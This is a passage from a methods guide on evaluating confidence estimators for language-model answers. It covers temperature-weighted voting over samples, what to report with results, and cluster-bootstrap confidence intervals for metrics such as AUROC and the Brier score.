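$$w_i=\frac{\exp(c_i/T)}{\sum_{j=1}^{m}\exp(c_j/T)}$$

T controls how much confidence counts relative to frequency. At a very high T, the result is a plain majority vote, and as T approaches 0, the most confident sample wins. Suppose the answer is "Convex" in three samples, with a confidence of 0.5 each, and "Concave" in two, with 0.7 each. At T = 1, "Convex" wins because it has more votes, but "Concave" wins when T is below 0.49.

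This conversion can compensate for a narrow spread of scores. P(True)'s scores in these experiments were very similar, so it needed a low T. Tuning T raised its saving in samples from 32 to 46 per cent at a budget of ten. The gain in accuracy over a majority vote with the same number of samples was only 1.1 per cent. The final test should therefore compare the method with a majority vote on held-out questions. If the weighted vote isn't more accurate and doesn't use less compute, the system doesn't need a confidence estimator for this task.

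### What to publish with the results

A comparison is useful to others only if they can see which cases it covers. The report should print every answering, confidence and judge prompt in full, along with the sampling temperature and the number of samples. It should name the judge's exact version and give the judge's agreement with people, separately for correctness and for grouping. For trained or calibrated estimators, it should also give the source of the labelled answers. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, a 2026 study of mathematical questions, lists calibration data among the factors that affect the quality of the estimates. It also notes that its controlled prompts leave long contexts and multi-turn conversations untested.

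For each model and dataset, the tester should also publish how much each filter removed, including the share of rewordings that kept the answer and the share of questions that entered the stability and sensitivity tests. The tester should also publish the share of answers without a usable confidence score. Xi and colleagues report that verbalised confidence gave a usable score for only 72 per cent of Qwen3-14B's answers on Natural Questions, while the probe gave one for all of them. If two estimators score different sets of answers, the tester should also compare them on the answers that both score.

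Confidence intervals should treat the question as the unit, because answers to the same question are not independent. A cluster bootstrap does this by drawing whole questions at random, with replacement, and recomputing the measure each time. In the simulation with uniformly distributed difficulty, a third of the variance in correctness lies between questions. With ten answers per question, the variance of the estimated accuracy is then 1 + 9 × 1/3 = 4 times as large as for independent answers, so the correct interval is twice as wide as one that assumes independence. When comparing two estimators, the tester should compute the difference between them on each redrawn set, since both are evaluated on the same hard and easy questions.

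With 1,000 questions and 30 per cent correct answers, an AUROC of 0.83 for a single model has a 95 per cent interval of roughly ±0.03. The difference on PopQA between sequence likelihood (0.83) and P(IK) (0.82) may therefore be due to chance. The published averages don't include intervals.

Finally, each estimator's row should include the standard deviation of its confidences over all answers and the Brier score of a constant confidence equal to the model's accuracy. These two numbers let readers recognise an estimator that looks robust and well calibrated only because it gives nearly every answer the same score.
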